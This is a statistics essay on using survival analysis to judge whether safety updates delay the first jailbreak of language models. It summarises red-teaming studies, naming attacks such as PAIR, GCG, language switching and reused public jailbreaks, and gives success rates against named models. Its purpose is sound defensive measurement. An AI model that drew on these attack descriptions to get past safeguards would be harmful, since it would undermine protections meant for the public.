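# Does a safety update delay the first jailbreak? Covariate-adjusted survival curves and the problem of unbroken versions

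## The question and the survival analysis it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding agents, can help with many tasks that their developers don't want them to help with, so developers add safeguards. One safeguard is refusal training, which is further training to make the model decline harmful requests more reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), lists it alongside filters on the model's input and output and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. It defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past these safeguards.

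A safety update is a change meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Each update produces a new version, which is one deployed or tested state of the model together with any filters around it. Suppose testers broke the old version quickly, and the developer then ships an update consisting of more refusal training. The testers attack the new version until their budget runs out, and many of their requests have still not got through. Someone, perhaps a safety lead or an outside auditor, now has to say whether the update delayed the first jailbreak, and by how long.

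Delay is worth measuring because outright prevention is hard to achieve. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had by late 2025 found a way past the safeguards of every system it tried. Over six months, though, the time it needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. A tally of broken models would miss this roughly fortyfold increase, because it would stand at 100 percent both before and after. These figures don't establish whether any particular update caused the increase. Davies stresses that attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of an update with everything else that changed in the meantime.

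The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works within a fixed budget, say ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a model that complies on the first attempt gets the same 100 percent score as one that complies only on the tenth. They instead measured how much computation the attacker used, on 200 harmful requests with up to ten attempts at each.

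One of their comparisons, which is close to the question here, tests Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, against a variant with extra safety training. Under an automated attack named PAIR, the success rate was 98 percent for the plain model and 75 percent for the variant, and the average computation an attacker had used by the time half the requests succeeded rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations. Under an attack that uses stock templates and needs less computation, the success rate fell only from 86 to 83 percent, and the computation rose by about 16 percent. Under GCG, which needs access to the model's internal weights, attackers succeeded on 67 percent of requests to the variant, compared with 36 percent for the plain model. Any claim that this training delayed a jailbreak therefore has to specify the attacker.

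### Times, curves and cases that nobody saw break

Instead of a success rate, a study can record when each jailbreak came. The time to first jailbreak, T, is the amount of attack effort or elapsed time before the first success that meets a stated definition. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) counts T in repeats of the same prompt. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counts it in attack strategies, each a plan that an automated attacker pursues for up to ten turns of conversation. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts it in generated responses, and the prompt need not be hostile. All three papers use tools from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use for times to death or relapse.

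The survival curve S(t) is the probability that no jailbreak has come by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. (Talokar and colleagues also plot 1 − S(t), which they call the discovery function.) The hazard h(t) is the chance of a first jailbreak at time t among the cases still unbroken just before t:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

When time comes in whole attempts, either of these determines the other, because a case is unbroken after t attempts only if it came through each of them:

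S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A single point on the survival curve does not determine the rest of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, publishes the chance of a break on the first attempt, which is 1 − S(1). For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4 percent on requests about chemical weapons in November 2026. If the hazard stayed at 1.4 percent on every later attempt, half of all cases would have broken by attempt 50. But the same figure could come from a few easy requests among many that are close to impossible, in which case the hazard would drop after the first attempts and the curve would level off far above one half.

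A case is right-censored if it is still unbroken when observation stops at a censoring time C, so we know only that T exceeds C. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, lists the ways this happens with patients: the study closes before the event, the patient drops out of contact, or something else happens that makes further follow-up impossible. Similarly, observation in a jailbreak test can stop because the budget runs out, an attacker loses interest, or the developer withdraws the version partway through.

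For each case, the analyst therefore records two things: the smaller of T and C, and whether a jailbreak happened. Davidov and colleagues liken their limited sampling budget to a clinical trial that ends with some patients still alive. Recording whether a jailbreak happened matters because, to use their numbers, a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe answer per response will almost certainly look as clean after ten responses as a prompt with no such chance.

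FAR.AI has results for both broken and unbroken models, measured in dollars instead of time. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. Because the $14,000 is a lower limit, averaging it with the $300 or subtracting one from the other would wrongly treat both as the cost of an observed break.

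### The Kaplan-Meier estimator on six requests

The standard way to estimate S(t) from such data is the estimator that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every time tᵢ ≤ t at which a jailbreak occurred

Here dᵢ is the number of cases that broke at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unbroken and still under test just before tᵢ. The fraction dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the hazard, so the formula is the earlier product with observed shares in place of probabilities. A censored case counts in nᵢ until testers stop working on it, and it never counts in dᵢ.

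In an invented example of six requests, three produced a jailbreak, at attempts 2, 4 and 4. The testers stopped trying the other three after attempts 3, 6 and 6, without a jailbreak.

| Attempt | Unbroken and under test just before | Jailbreaks | Stopped, still unbroken | Estimated hazard | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/4 | 0.833 × 2/4 = 0.417 |
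| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.417 |

At attempt 4, only four requests remain under test, because one has broken and the testers have given up on another. Two of the four break, which halves the curve to 0.417. It stays there up to attempt 6, where the data end, and the estimator gives no estimate beyond that point.

Counting jailbreaks also gives 0.417 and shows more clearly how the estimator treats the abandoned request. Nobody knows whether that request would have broken at attempt 4. Half of the four requests still being tested broke at that attempt, so the estimator in effect counts the abandoned one as half broken. That makes 3.5 jailbreaks out of 6, and 1 − 3.5/6 = 0.417. The half is a reasonable guess provided that the testers did not stop for a reason related to how soon the request would have broken.

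People who do not use the estimator tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to drop the unbroken cases because they see no jailbreak time to analyse. In the example, this leaves three requests, all broken by attempt 4, so the estimate of S(4) is 0. The error is smaller in larger datasets, but it still makes survival times look too short. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 cases with a true median time of 25, under a scheme that censors about 31 percent of cases on average. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the median was 25.09 with all cases included and 22.06 with the censored cases dropped.

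A similar problem has already appeared in jailbreak research. Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating every prompt up to ten times, and reports a median time to jailbreak of 2 attempts for both Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini. But the survival curve for Llama 3.2 is still at 0.90 after ten attempts, so the median lies beyond the end of the test, and the reported 2 can only describe the six prompts that broke. For Phi-3 Mini the curve is at 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, which puts the median between attempts 6 and 10. The published medians make the two models look equally fragile, even though nine in ten prompts were still unbroken on Llama 3.2 at the end of the test and fewer than half were on Phi-3 Mini.

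Dropping the unbroken cases is an especially serious mistake when judging an update, because a successful update leaves more cases unbroken and dropping them removes the evidence in its favour.

The opposite mistake is to treat every unbroken case as if it had lasted to the end of the test. In the example, the request that testers abandoned after attempt 3 becomes a request that held out for six, three of six count as survivors, and the estimate is 0.50 where Kaplan-Meier gives 0.417. Gil, Miranda-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Management and Proportion of Lost to Follow-Up Cases*, ran a version of this on records from three Colombian cancer registries. They marked a random 1 to 20 percent of patients as lost and entered them as alive at the end of the period. Estimated survival came out too high every time, and the excess was largest for stomach cancer, which had the poorest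 prognosis of the three cancers they studied. (When they deleted the lost patients instead, the bias averaged out to nothing. But they had picked those patients without regard to who had died, which is very different from deleting everyone who survived.)

A milder practice is to leave out only the cases with short follow-up. For the six requests, that means discarding the one abandoned after attempt 3 and reporting three jailbreaks out of five, or 60 percent, compared with the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 58 percent. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a medical statistics paper, makes the objection using five-year survival. Patients with short follow-up are counted if they die but excluded if they were alive when last seen, which inflates the death rate. The practice also excludes a man last seen alive at four years and eleven months, just as it excludes one followed for a month.

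The success rate at the end of testing counts every case, and when every case gets the same budget, it is a correct estimate of one point on the survival curve. Topol's testers gave each prompt up to ten tries, so a success rate of 10 percent is equivalent to a survival of 0.90 at attempt ten. The rate leaves out everything before that point. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81 percent of patients relapsed under one treatment and 69 percent under the other, but the median time without relapse was 232 days under the first and 402 under the second.

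With unequal attempt budgets, the success rate can mislead even about the end point. In another constructed example, an update has no effect, and both versions have a hazard of 10 percent at every attempt. Testers give each request ten attempts on the old version but only three on the new one. The expected success rates are 65 percent and 27 percent, so the new version looks much safer only because testing stopped earlier. Kaplan-Meier curves for the two versions would coincide up to attempt 3, apart from sampling noise, and the new version would have no curve after that.

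### Two times for every case

The estimator gives a separate curve for each version, but the developer is asking about the same cases under both versions. T(0) is the time to first jailbreak that a case would have under the old version, and T(1) is the time the same case would have under the updated version. If a request would break the old version at attempt 4 and the updated version at attempt 9, then T(0) = 4, T(1) = 9, and the update delays that jailbreak by five attempts.

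Testers see only one of the two times for each case. A laboratory can give both versions the same written request, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did, but a case usually includes an attacker. Someone who has already beaten the old version brings that practice to the new one, so the second attempt does not measure T(1). Outside the laboratory, most attackers meet whichever version is live that week.

Since nobody can observe the delay in individual cases, we have to compare the versions at the population level. *adjustedCurves* (Denz and Timmesfeld, 2024), a guide to software for this purpose, defines the target as the counterfactual survival curve, which is the curve that would result if every case in a stated population faced a given version. There is one such curve for T(0) and one for T(1), and the gap between them at time t is the effect of the update on the chance of being unbroken at t.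 In a large trial that assigns versions at random, the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve for each group estimates the corresponding counterfactual curve. Without random assignment it generally does not, and two separate problems make the counterfactual curves hard to estimate.

One problem is that the two versions may have faced different cases. Davies reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. If the old version faced mostly requests for other harmful content and the new version mostly biological ones, the new version's survival curve would lie far above the old one's even if the update had changed nothing. We can use recorded features of each case (covariates, written X) to compare the versions over the same mix of requests and attackers, but this works only under assumptions about the features that nobody recorded.

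The other difficulty is the unbroken cases. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the request abandoned after attempt 3 was as likely to be broken later as the requests that stayed under test. If the testers abandoned it because it looked hopeless, it would probably have lasted longer than those, and the estimated curve is too low. If they moved on because they had nearly broken it and wanted to finish in a later round, the curve is too high. Giving both versions the same mix of requests does not fix this bias.

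## Choosing the subject, the clock and the event

Drawing a survival curve requires deciding what counts as one case, what the time axis measures and which outcome ends a case. Two teams that decide differently can disagree about whether an update delayed the first jailbreak, even with the same test records.

A case, or subject, can be a single harmful request, a red-team session in which one attacker or team works on a version for a set period, or the version as a whole. People who ask how long a model lasted before a jailbreak usually mean the whole version. But an update gives only two versions to compare, the old and the new, and one observation on each side is not enough to estimate a survival curve. Requests are much more numerous, and Topol uses them, as do Talokar and colleagues.

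A good curve for requests can go with a short life for the version, because the version gives its first harmful answer as soon as its weakest request breaks. In a constructed example, 100 requests break independently of one another, and an update raises each request's chance of surviving ten attempts from 0.90 to 0.99. That is a large improvement. Yet the chance that the version gets through the test without a single harmful answer is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. (Before the update it was close to zero.)

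Sessions suit events that take a team days of work, such as finding a universal jailbreak. Having several teams attack the same version gives more than one observation, but a team that has heard what worked for another is no longer independent. Requests may not be independent either. Talokar and colleagues test 176 prompt instances, which are 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each. Wordings of one behaviour probably break at similar times, so the instances carry less information than 176 unrelated requests would. The confidence intervals on their curves are probably too narrow, because the formula behind them assumes independent instances.

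### One test read three ways

Topol drew requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, taking 20 each from the categories of misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. The targets were Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, all with three to four billion parameters. An automated judge decided whether each answer was a jailbreak. At the tenth try, survival was 0.93 for Qwen3-4B, 0.90 for Llama 3.2 and 0.48 for Phi-3 Mini.

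Topol compares the curves with the log-rank test. At each try on which a request breaks, this test compares the number of breaks on each model with the number expected if both models had the same hazard, then adds up the differences. Phi-3 Mini broke sooner than Llama 3.2 (test statistic 24.9) and Qwen3-4B (31.2), with both p-values below 0.0001. There was no clear difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-4B (0.49, p = 0.48).

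Most of the gap comes from misinformation, where 16 of 20 requests broke Phi-3 Mini, one broke Llama 3.2 and three broke Qwen3-4B. On illegal activities, no pair of models differs at the 5 percent level. On general harm, none of the 20 requests broke Qwen3-4B. It differs clearly from Phi-3 Mini in that category (p = 0.0003) but only weakly from Llama 3.2 (p = 0.037), and the second difference would not be significant after correcting for the nine comparisons by category.

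Other published medians have the same fault as the median of 2 for Llama 3.2. Qwen3-4B's reported median of 6 comes from four requests out of 60, and Llama 3.2's reported median of 7 on misinformation comes from a single request, which was broken on the seventh try.

Topol also calls the censoring "informative", meaning that a request still unbroken after ten tries is evidence of robustness. But in survival analysis, censoring is informative if the time at which observation stopped carries information about when the break would have happened. That kind of censoring biases the Kaplan-Meier curve, and Topol's limitations section assumes it is absent. The assumption is safe in this design because testing of every unbroken request stopped at ten tries, whatever the model had answered.

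The same records lead to quite different conclusions if we change the subject and the event. We calculated the results in the table from Topol's published figures. For the last row, we used FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak and treated asking up to ten times as the technique.

| Subject | Event | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A harmful answer to that request | 31 of 60 broke | 6 of 60 broke | 4 of 60 broke |
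| Version | A harmful answer to any request | Broke on try 1 | Broke by try 2 | Broke by try 4 |
| Version | Harmful answers to more than three quarters of a category | Broke between tries 6 and 10 | Unbroken | Unbroken |

Depending on the threshold, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-4B resist at least nine requests in ten, fail within four rounds of asking, or never fail. Phi-3 Mini crosses the last threshold only on misinformation, and only barely, with exactly 15 of the 20 requests broken by try 5.

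### What one unit of time buys

When testers repeat an identical prompt, each try is another draw from the same lottery. Davidov and colleagues note that if the responses to a prompt are independent and each has probability p of being unsafe, T follows a geometric distribution:

P(T > t) = (1 − p)ᵗ

The hazard for that prompt is then p at every try. Topol nevertheless finds that the hazard for Phi-3 Mini falls over the ten tries, and suggests that its safeguards weaken during an early window. But if every try opens a new conversation, the model carries nothing over, so its safeguards can't weaken from one try to the next. A simpler explanation is that the easy requests break first, leaving the hard ones. In the first five tries 26 of the 60 requests broke, and in the next five only 5 of the remaining 34 did.

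Talokar and colleagues count whole strategies instead, so ten units on their clock represent much more effort than ten on Topol's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that mismatches like this have made published comparisons misleading. In one comparison, the reported success rate was 89 percent for an attack on Llama 2 13B and 31 percent for a rival attack. The first attack drew 392 responses to each request and in effect needed only one to succeed, while the rival drew only one. Even a 1 percent chance of success per response gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, and they argue that a study should include the attacker's resources in its definition of what it measures.

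Changing the allowance can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, first ran one attack with a single response per request and another with up to 25, and the success rates were 32 and 64 percent. With at most five responses for each attack, the rates became 66 and 16 percent. (The second attack also lost four of its five separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

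The UK AI Security Institute's figures use expert hours as the clock, which include the planning and dead ends that a count of attempts leaves out. However, experts can make more attempts per hour when their tools improve, so the amount of attacking an hour represents changes over time.

Days since release is the hardest clock to interpret, because the daily hazard is roughly the chance of success per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts that day. In a hypothetical example, each attempt on the old version succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a day. The median time to the first jailbreak is about 6,900 attempts, or seven days. An update then halves the probability, but the attention around its launch raises attempts to 4,000 a day. The median doubles to about 13,900 attempts but falls to three and a half days, because attackers are making attempts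 four times as fast.

A version that launched quietly would look safer than it is, because few people would be trying to break it. New attack techniques also appear over time, so a newer version may face attacks that nobody had when the old one came out. Days are the right unit for measuring how long the public was protected, but to judge the update itself, a developer needs a record of how many attempts were made in those days.

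### What counts as a jailbreak

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in plain wording, 100 times each. When any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a jailbreak, all 50 requests succeeded. The share was 80 percent when a trained classifier judged the responses, 50 percent when a Qwen3 model scored how specific and convincing they were, and about 42 percent when one of the researchers read them informally. Some of the difference comes from incoherent text, which contains no refusal but doesn't help either.

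Topol's judge sorts responses into five levels and counts the top two as jailbreaks. These are direct compliance and responses that refuse the overall goal but still give the specific steps. If only direct compliance counted, each survival curve would be the same or higher.

The choice between a single harmful answer and a universal jailbreak also matters because an update can delay one without delaying the other. Suppose a developer trains a model to resist a widely shared technique that worked on nearly every harmful request. The next universal jailbreak may take much longer to find, while isolated harmful answers turn up as often as before. The update would then hinder someone who needs the model's help throughout a long and dangerous project, but not someone who needs a single abusive message.

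Talokar and colleagues test AI agents, models that can act through software tools, with a framework called STING. In STING, a jailbreak means the agent has completed every step of an attacker's plan. Within ten strategies in English, this happened for about 85 percent of prompt instances with Qwen3-Next, 68 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2, 60 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, 44 percent with GPT-5.1 and 29 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' discovery curves keep a consistent order as the number of strategies grows, and the researchers summarise each curve by the area beneath it, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery.

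They also ask whether the language of the attack matters, using a Cox model, which assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every time. They stratify it by harmful intent:

h(s | intent i, language x) = h₀ᵢ(s) × exp(βx)

Here s counts strategies, and h₀ᵢ(s) is a separate baseline hazard for each intent i. The model compares languages only within the same intent, so an intent that is easy in every language cannot distort the result. In 13 of 18 comparisons with English, the 95 percent interval for the hazard ratio includes 1, the value for no difference.

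One of the exceptions shows that the choice of event can change which language looks safer. Qwen3-Next had a lower hazard in Telugu than in English, but it did slightly worse in Telugu (74.1 against 72.6) on a graded score that gives partial credit for actions such as calling the expected tools. In some conversations, the agent called the tools but did not produce what the attacker wanted, which raised the score without completing a jailbreak.

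GPT-5.1 broke on 44 percent of instances in English and on 53 percent in its worst language. Pooling the seven languages, so that an instance counts as broken when an attack in any of them succeeds, raises the figure to 77 percent. Talokar and colleagues take the pooled figure as a measure of the risk from attackers who switch languages. However, the pooled attacker has up to 70 strategies instead of ten, so some of the increase would probably have appeared if the attacker had kept trying in English.

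### Judge errors move the date of the break

Both studies rely on automated judges, whose mistakes distort the event times. When the judge flags a harmless response as harmful, testing of that request stops and T is too short. When it misses a harmful response, T is too long, or the request enters the data as censored even though the jailbreak succeeded.

Topol checked the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against human labels on 749 cases from another dataset. The judge agreed with the labels in 76.5 percent of cases and disagreed in 17.1 percent, and the rest fell into a low-risk level that Topol counted as inconclusive. Talokar and colleagues had people check conversations in all seven languages. The judge that detects refusals had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 on 570 samples, and the judge that decides whether a step is complete had 0.99 and 0.94 on 260 samples. Precision is the share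 of the judge's positive labels that people confirmed, and recall is the share of actual positives that the judge caught. These checks are reassuring for STING. Topol's 76.5 percent agreement is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed jailbreaks.

False alarms are the greater danger in a long test because each response is another chance for one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, independently each time, it would flag 39.5 percent of requests at least once in 50 tries. The survival curve for a version that never gave a harmful answer would then fall to about 0.6.

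This works against a successful update, because the version that lasts longer also collects more false alarms. If r is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the hazard that testers observe is:

observed hazard = r × p + f × (1 − p)

In a hypothetical example, an update lowers p, the chance of a jailbreak on each attempt, from 5 percent to 1 percent. The median time to first jailbreak then rises from 14 attempts to 69. If the scoring method detects 90 percent of real jailbreaks (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2 percent of failed attempts (f = 0.02), testers would see medians of 11 and 24, a delay of 13 attempts instead of 55.

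Using the same judge for both versions does not solve the problem if its errors differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's outputs. A safety update could easily have this effect, since refusal training changes how a model words its answers.

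*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that judges' accuracy varies between models. Human annotators labelled more than 6,000 responses to attacks, and four automated judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of them. On plain harmful requests, one judge correctly labelled 45 percent of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. The annotators saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so these figures describe difficult cases, not judging in general. However, flagged responses are the ones that end a survival time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. In a survival study, testers could continue after a flag and date the jailbreak by the first response that a person confirms.

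### Breaks that fall between two tests

Periodic testing can't show exactly when a version was first broken, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose a developer tests a live version every 30 days against all the attack techniques then in circulation, and the version passes on day 30 but fails on day 60. The first technique that works appeared after day 30 and no later than day 60, so T is interval-censored, meaning we know only the range it falls in.

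The break may have happened before day 60, when it was recorded. Malaria researchers face the same problem, because they usually see patients at scheduled visits and an infection can return between two of them. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials for uncomplicated Plasmodium falciparum* warns that treating visit dates as exact can bias the estimate in either direction, and that the bias tends to grow with the gap between visits. In the Ugandan data that the paper analyses, though, treating the dates as exact made little difference.

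Recording breaks late could distort the evaluation of an update more if the two versions had different test schedules. Suppose the developer tested the old version weekly and the new one every 30 days. If breaks were spread evenly between tests, the recorded dates would be late by an average of 3.5 days for the old version and 15 days for the new one. An update with no effect would then appear to delay the first jailbreak by 11.5 days.

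The standard remedy is an estimator that Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the survival curve that makes the observed intervals most probable, as *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* explains. For a case that broke after day L and no later than day R, the probability of the interval is S(L) − S(R), and the estimator maximises the product of these probabilities over all cases.

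A constructed example with five cases shows how the estimator works. Two cases broke between days 0 and 10, and one between days 10 and 20. A fourth was not tested on day 10 and had broken by day 20, while the fifth was still unbroken on day 20. The fourth case could belong to either interval, so the estimator first assigns half of it to each. The first interval then has 2.5 of the 4 breaks, so the estimator changes the split to 62.5% and 37.5%. Repeating this step makes the split converge to two thirds and one third. The first interval then holds 2⅔ of the five cases, so S(10) = 0.47, and S(20) = 0.20.

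Recording each break at the test that revealed it would give S(10) = 0.60, and placing each at the middle of its interval would give 0.40. All three methods give the same estimate at day 20. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* reports a similar pattern for midpoints, which can distort the early part of a curve but leave the estimate at the end of a trial unbiased if censoring is independent.

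Turnbull's estimator does not determine the shape of the curve inside an interval. It also assumes that the timing of the tests is unrelated to the timing of the breaks. A team violates that assumption if it runs an extra test because it has heard rumours of a jailbreak.

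## What it would mean for the update to cause the delay

Once a study has fixed its cases, its clock and its event, the effect of an update at time t is the difference between two counterfactual survival curves:

Δ(t) = P(T(1) > t) − P(T(0) > t)

If 60 percent of cases would still be unbroken after five hours under the updated version and 35 percent under the old one, Δ at five hours is 0.25. Δ can be large at one hour and zero at twenty if the update slows attackers down without stopping them. Because Δ averages over cases, it can be positive even if some cases would break sooner under the updated version.

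Both probabilities refer to the same population of requests and attackers, which a study has to specify because Δ depends on the mix. Suppose an update raises the chance of surviving five hours from 0.2 to 0.6 for requests about biological weapons and has no effect on other requests. Δ at five hours is 0.20 if half the requests in the population are about biological weapons, but 0.04 if only a tenth are. Both numbers are correct, but a developer worried mainly about bioterrorism needs Δ for a different population than a developer worried about everything users type.

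### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart, Model A and Model B. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak in each, and the time needed rose from ten minutes to over seven hours. A UK government press release from the same month, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The rise looks like an estimate of a safety update's effect on the delay, but it rests on one test of each system.

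Both tests concerned biological misuse, and both ended with a strong attack, which succeeded 98 percent of the time on Model A and 89 percent on Model B, according to the AI Security Institute. But the tests differed, or may have differed, in many other ways.

The two systems may come from different companies, since the Institute identifies them only as leading systems. That difference alone could produce a large gap. Davies says that among the latest models, those from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. General capability probably matters less, since in data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness.

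The safeguards around the models also changed. The AI Security Institute links recent progress against biological misuse to measures that companies adopted together: safety training, monitors that check conversations in real time, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Only the safety training is refusal training.

The attacks also differed. For Model A, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, and that Davies says the team knew of beforehand, so the ten minutes exclude the time its discoverer spent. The seven hours on Model B include developing a new jailbreak. Changes in the testers' skill probably work in the opposite direction. If they improved during those six months, Model B would have lasted even longer against them as they were when they broke Model A.

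Chance is not the main problem with this comparison. If both systems had the same constant hazard, two single break times would differ by a factor of 42 or more in only about 5 percent of such pairs. (Real attack times probably vary more than this, because a search can hinge on one lucky idea. The Institute also presents the pair as an example of progress, so it is not a random draw from the systems it tested.)

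It is harder to divide one ratio among several causes. The factor of 42 could come from new filters multiplying the time by 14 and the need for a new attack multiplying it by 3, with refusal training contributing nothing. If refusal training supplied the 14 instead and the filters did nothing, the two recorded times would be the same as in the first case. With one observation on each side of the update, no statistical method can tell these explanations apart.

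### What has to hold

More data would help only under certain assumptions. Denz, Klaaßen-Mielke and Timmesfeld (2022) review a range of adjustment methods in *A Comparison of Different Methods to Adjust Survival Curves for Confounders* and find that all of them need three: no unmeasured confounding, positivity, and no influence of one case's treatment on another case's survival. Denz and Timmesfeld add a fourth, that the treatment is well defined. Censored cases need a further assumption about why testing stopped. Each of the first four can fail in ways specific to model versions.

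A treatment is well defined if "the updated version" means the same thing for every case, or if any variations don't affect T. A model release usually bundles several changes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes additional safety training and a new system for two of the three models in the family. The system monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the output for a check if harmful content seems likely. On OpenAI's test of the model's own responses to prompts about severe biological misuse, the share that were not unsafe fell slightly, from 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol took longer to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, the new monitoring would be a likelier reason than better refusals.

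A study can define the treatment as the whole release, or as the refusal training alone with identical filters around both models. The second definition must also specify the filters, because the effect of the training depends on them. In a constructed example, refusal training cuts the chance that the model complies on each attempt from 10 to 5 percent. Without a filter, the median time to first jailbreak rises from 7 attempts to 14. With a filter that independently blocks nine in ten harmful answers, it rises from 69 to 139, an increase of 70 attempts instead of 7. If a developer changes the filter halfway through testing without announcing it, the treatment therefore changes too.

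The assumption of no unmeasured common causes is that, among cases with the same covariates X, the version a case meets is unrelated to its T(0) and T(1). This assumption can fail because developers often have a reason for shipping an update when they do. Suppose a powerful new jailbreak technique starts to spread, and the developer responds with more refusal training. Attackers who meet the updated version are then more likely to know the technique than those who met the old one. Unless the data include who knew it, the analysis will attribute the technique's effect to the update, and an update that helped could appear to have done harm. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients.

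Recording the difference is not always enough. Positivity requires that every kind of case in the population has a real chance of meeting each version:

0 < P(updated version | X = x) < 1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks. The pooled success rate was 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for its successor, Fable 5.1. The higher rate for Fable 5.1 may not reflect a loss of safety, because Franco tested it some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model to write the attacks. We know which attacker each version faced, but neither Fable model was tested against both, so the results can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the new attacker.

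Franco argues that a stronger attacker cannot explain all of the change in success rates. It should raise success by a similar proportion under both attacks, but the rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent for one-shot persuasion and only from 5.02 to 8.75 percent for an attack that uses the model's replies to search for a working prompt. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make any category safer, but success on child-safety requests under the search attack fell by almost half. That fall is good evidence that the model changed. The argument about proportions is weaker, because a single attempt with no feedback depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it, so a better writer might gain most there. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and says running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle the matter.

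That rerun is possible only while Fable 5 remains available. Once a developer retires a closed model, nobody can test new attacks on it to see how long it would have withstood them. A statistical model can fill such gaps only by extrapolating. *Counterfactual Inference in Duration Models with Random Censoring* (2019), an econometrics paper, requires overlap between the groups for its method because analyses that extrapolate the covariates may be invalid.

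Assigning versions to cases at random removes confounding by common causes, and it ensures positivity if every kind of case can receive either version. But randomisation does not make the treatment well defined or stop one case from affecting another, so *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) keeps a separate assumption covering these two issues even for randomised trials.

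### Attacks that carry over from one version to the next

If cases do not influence one another, T for each case depends only on the version that case meets. A drug given to one patient rarely changes how another patient responds, but anyone who finds a jailbreak on the old version can try it on the new one or publish it.

In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI evaluation, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. But a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on the new model without modification in every domain they tested.

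Carry-over can make a harmless update look damaging. In a hypothetical example, a team needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak on either version, and the same jailbreak works on both. If the team tests the old version first, it records seven hours for the old version and ten minutes for the updated one. The update seems to have cut the time by 98 percent, even though it had no effect. Using a separate team for each version doesn't prevent this if the first team posts its jailbreak.

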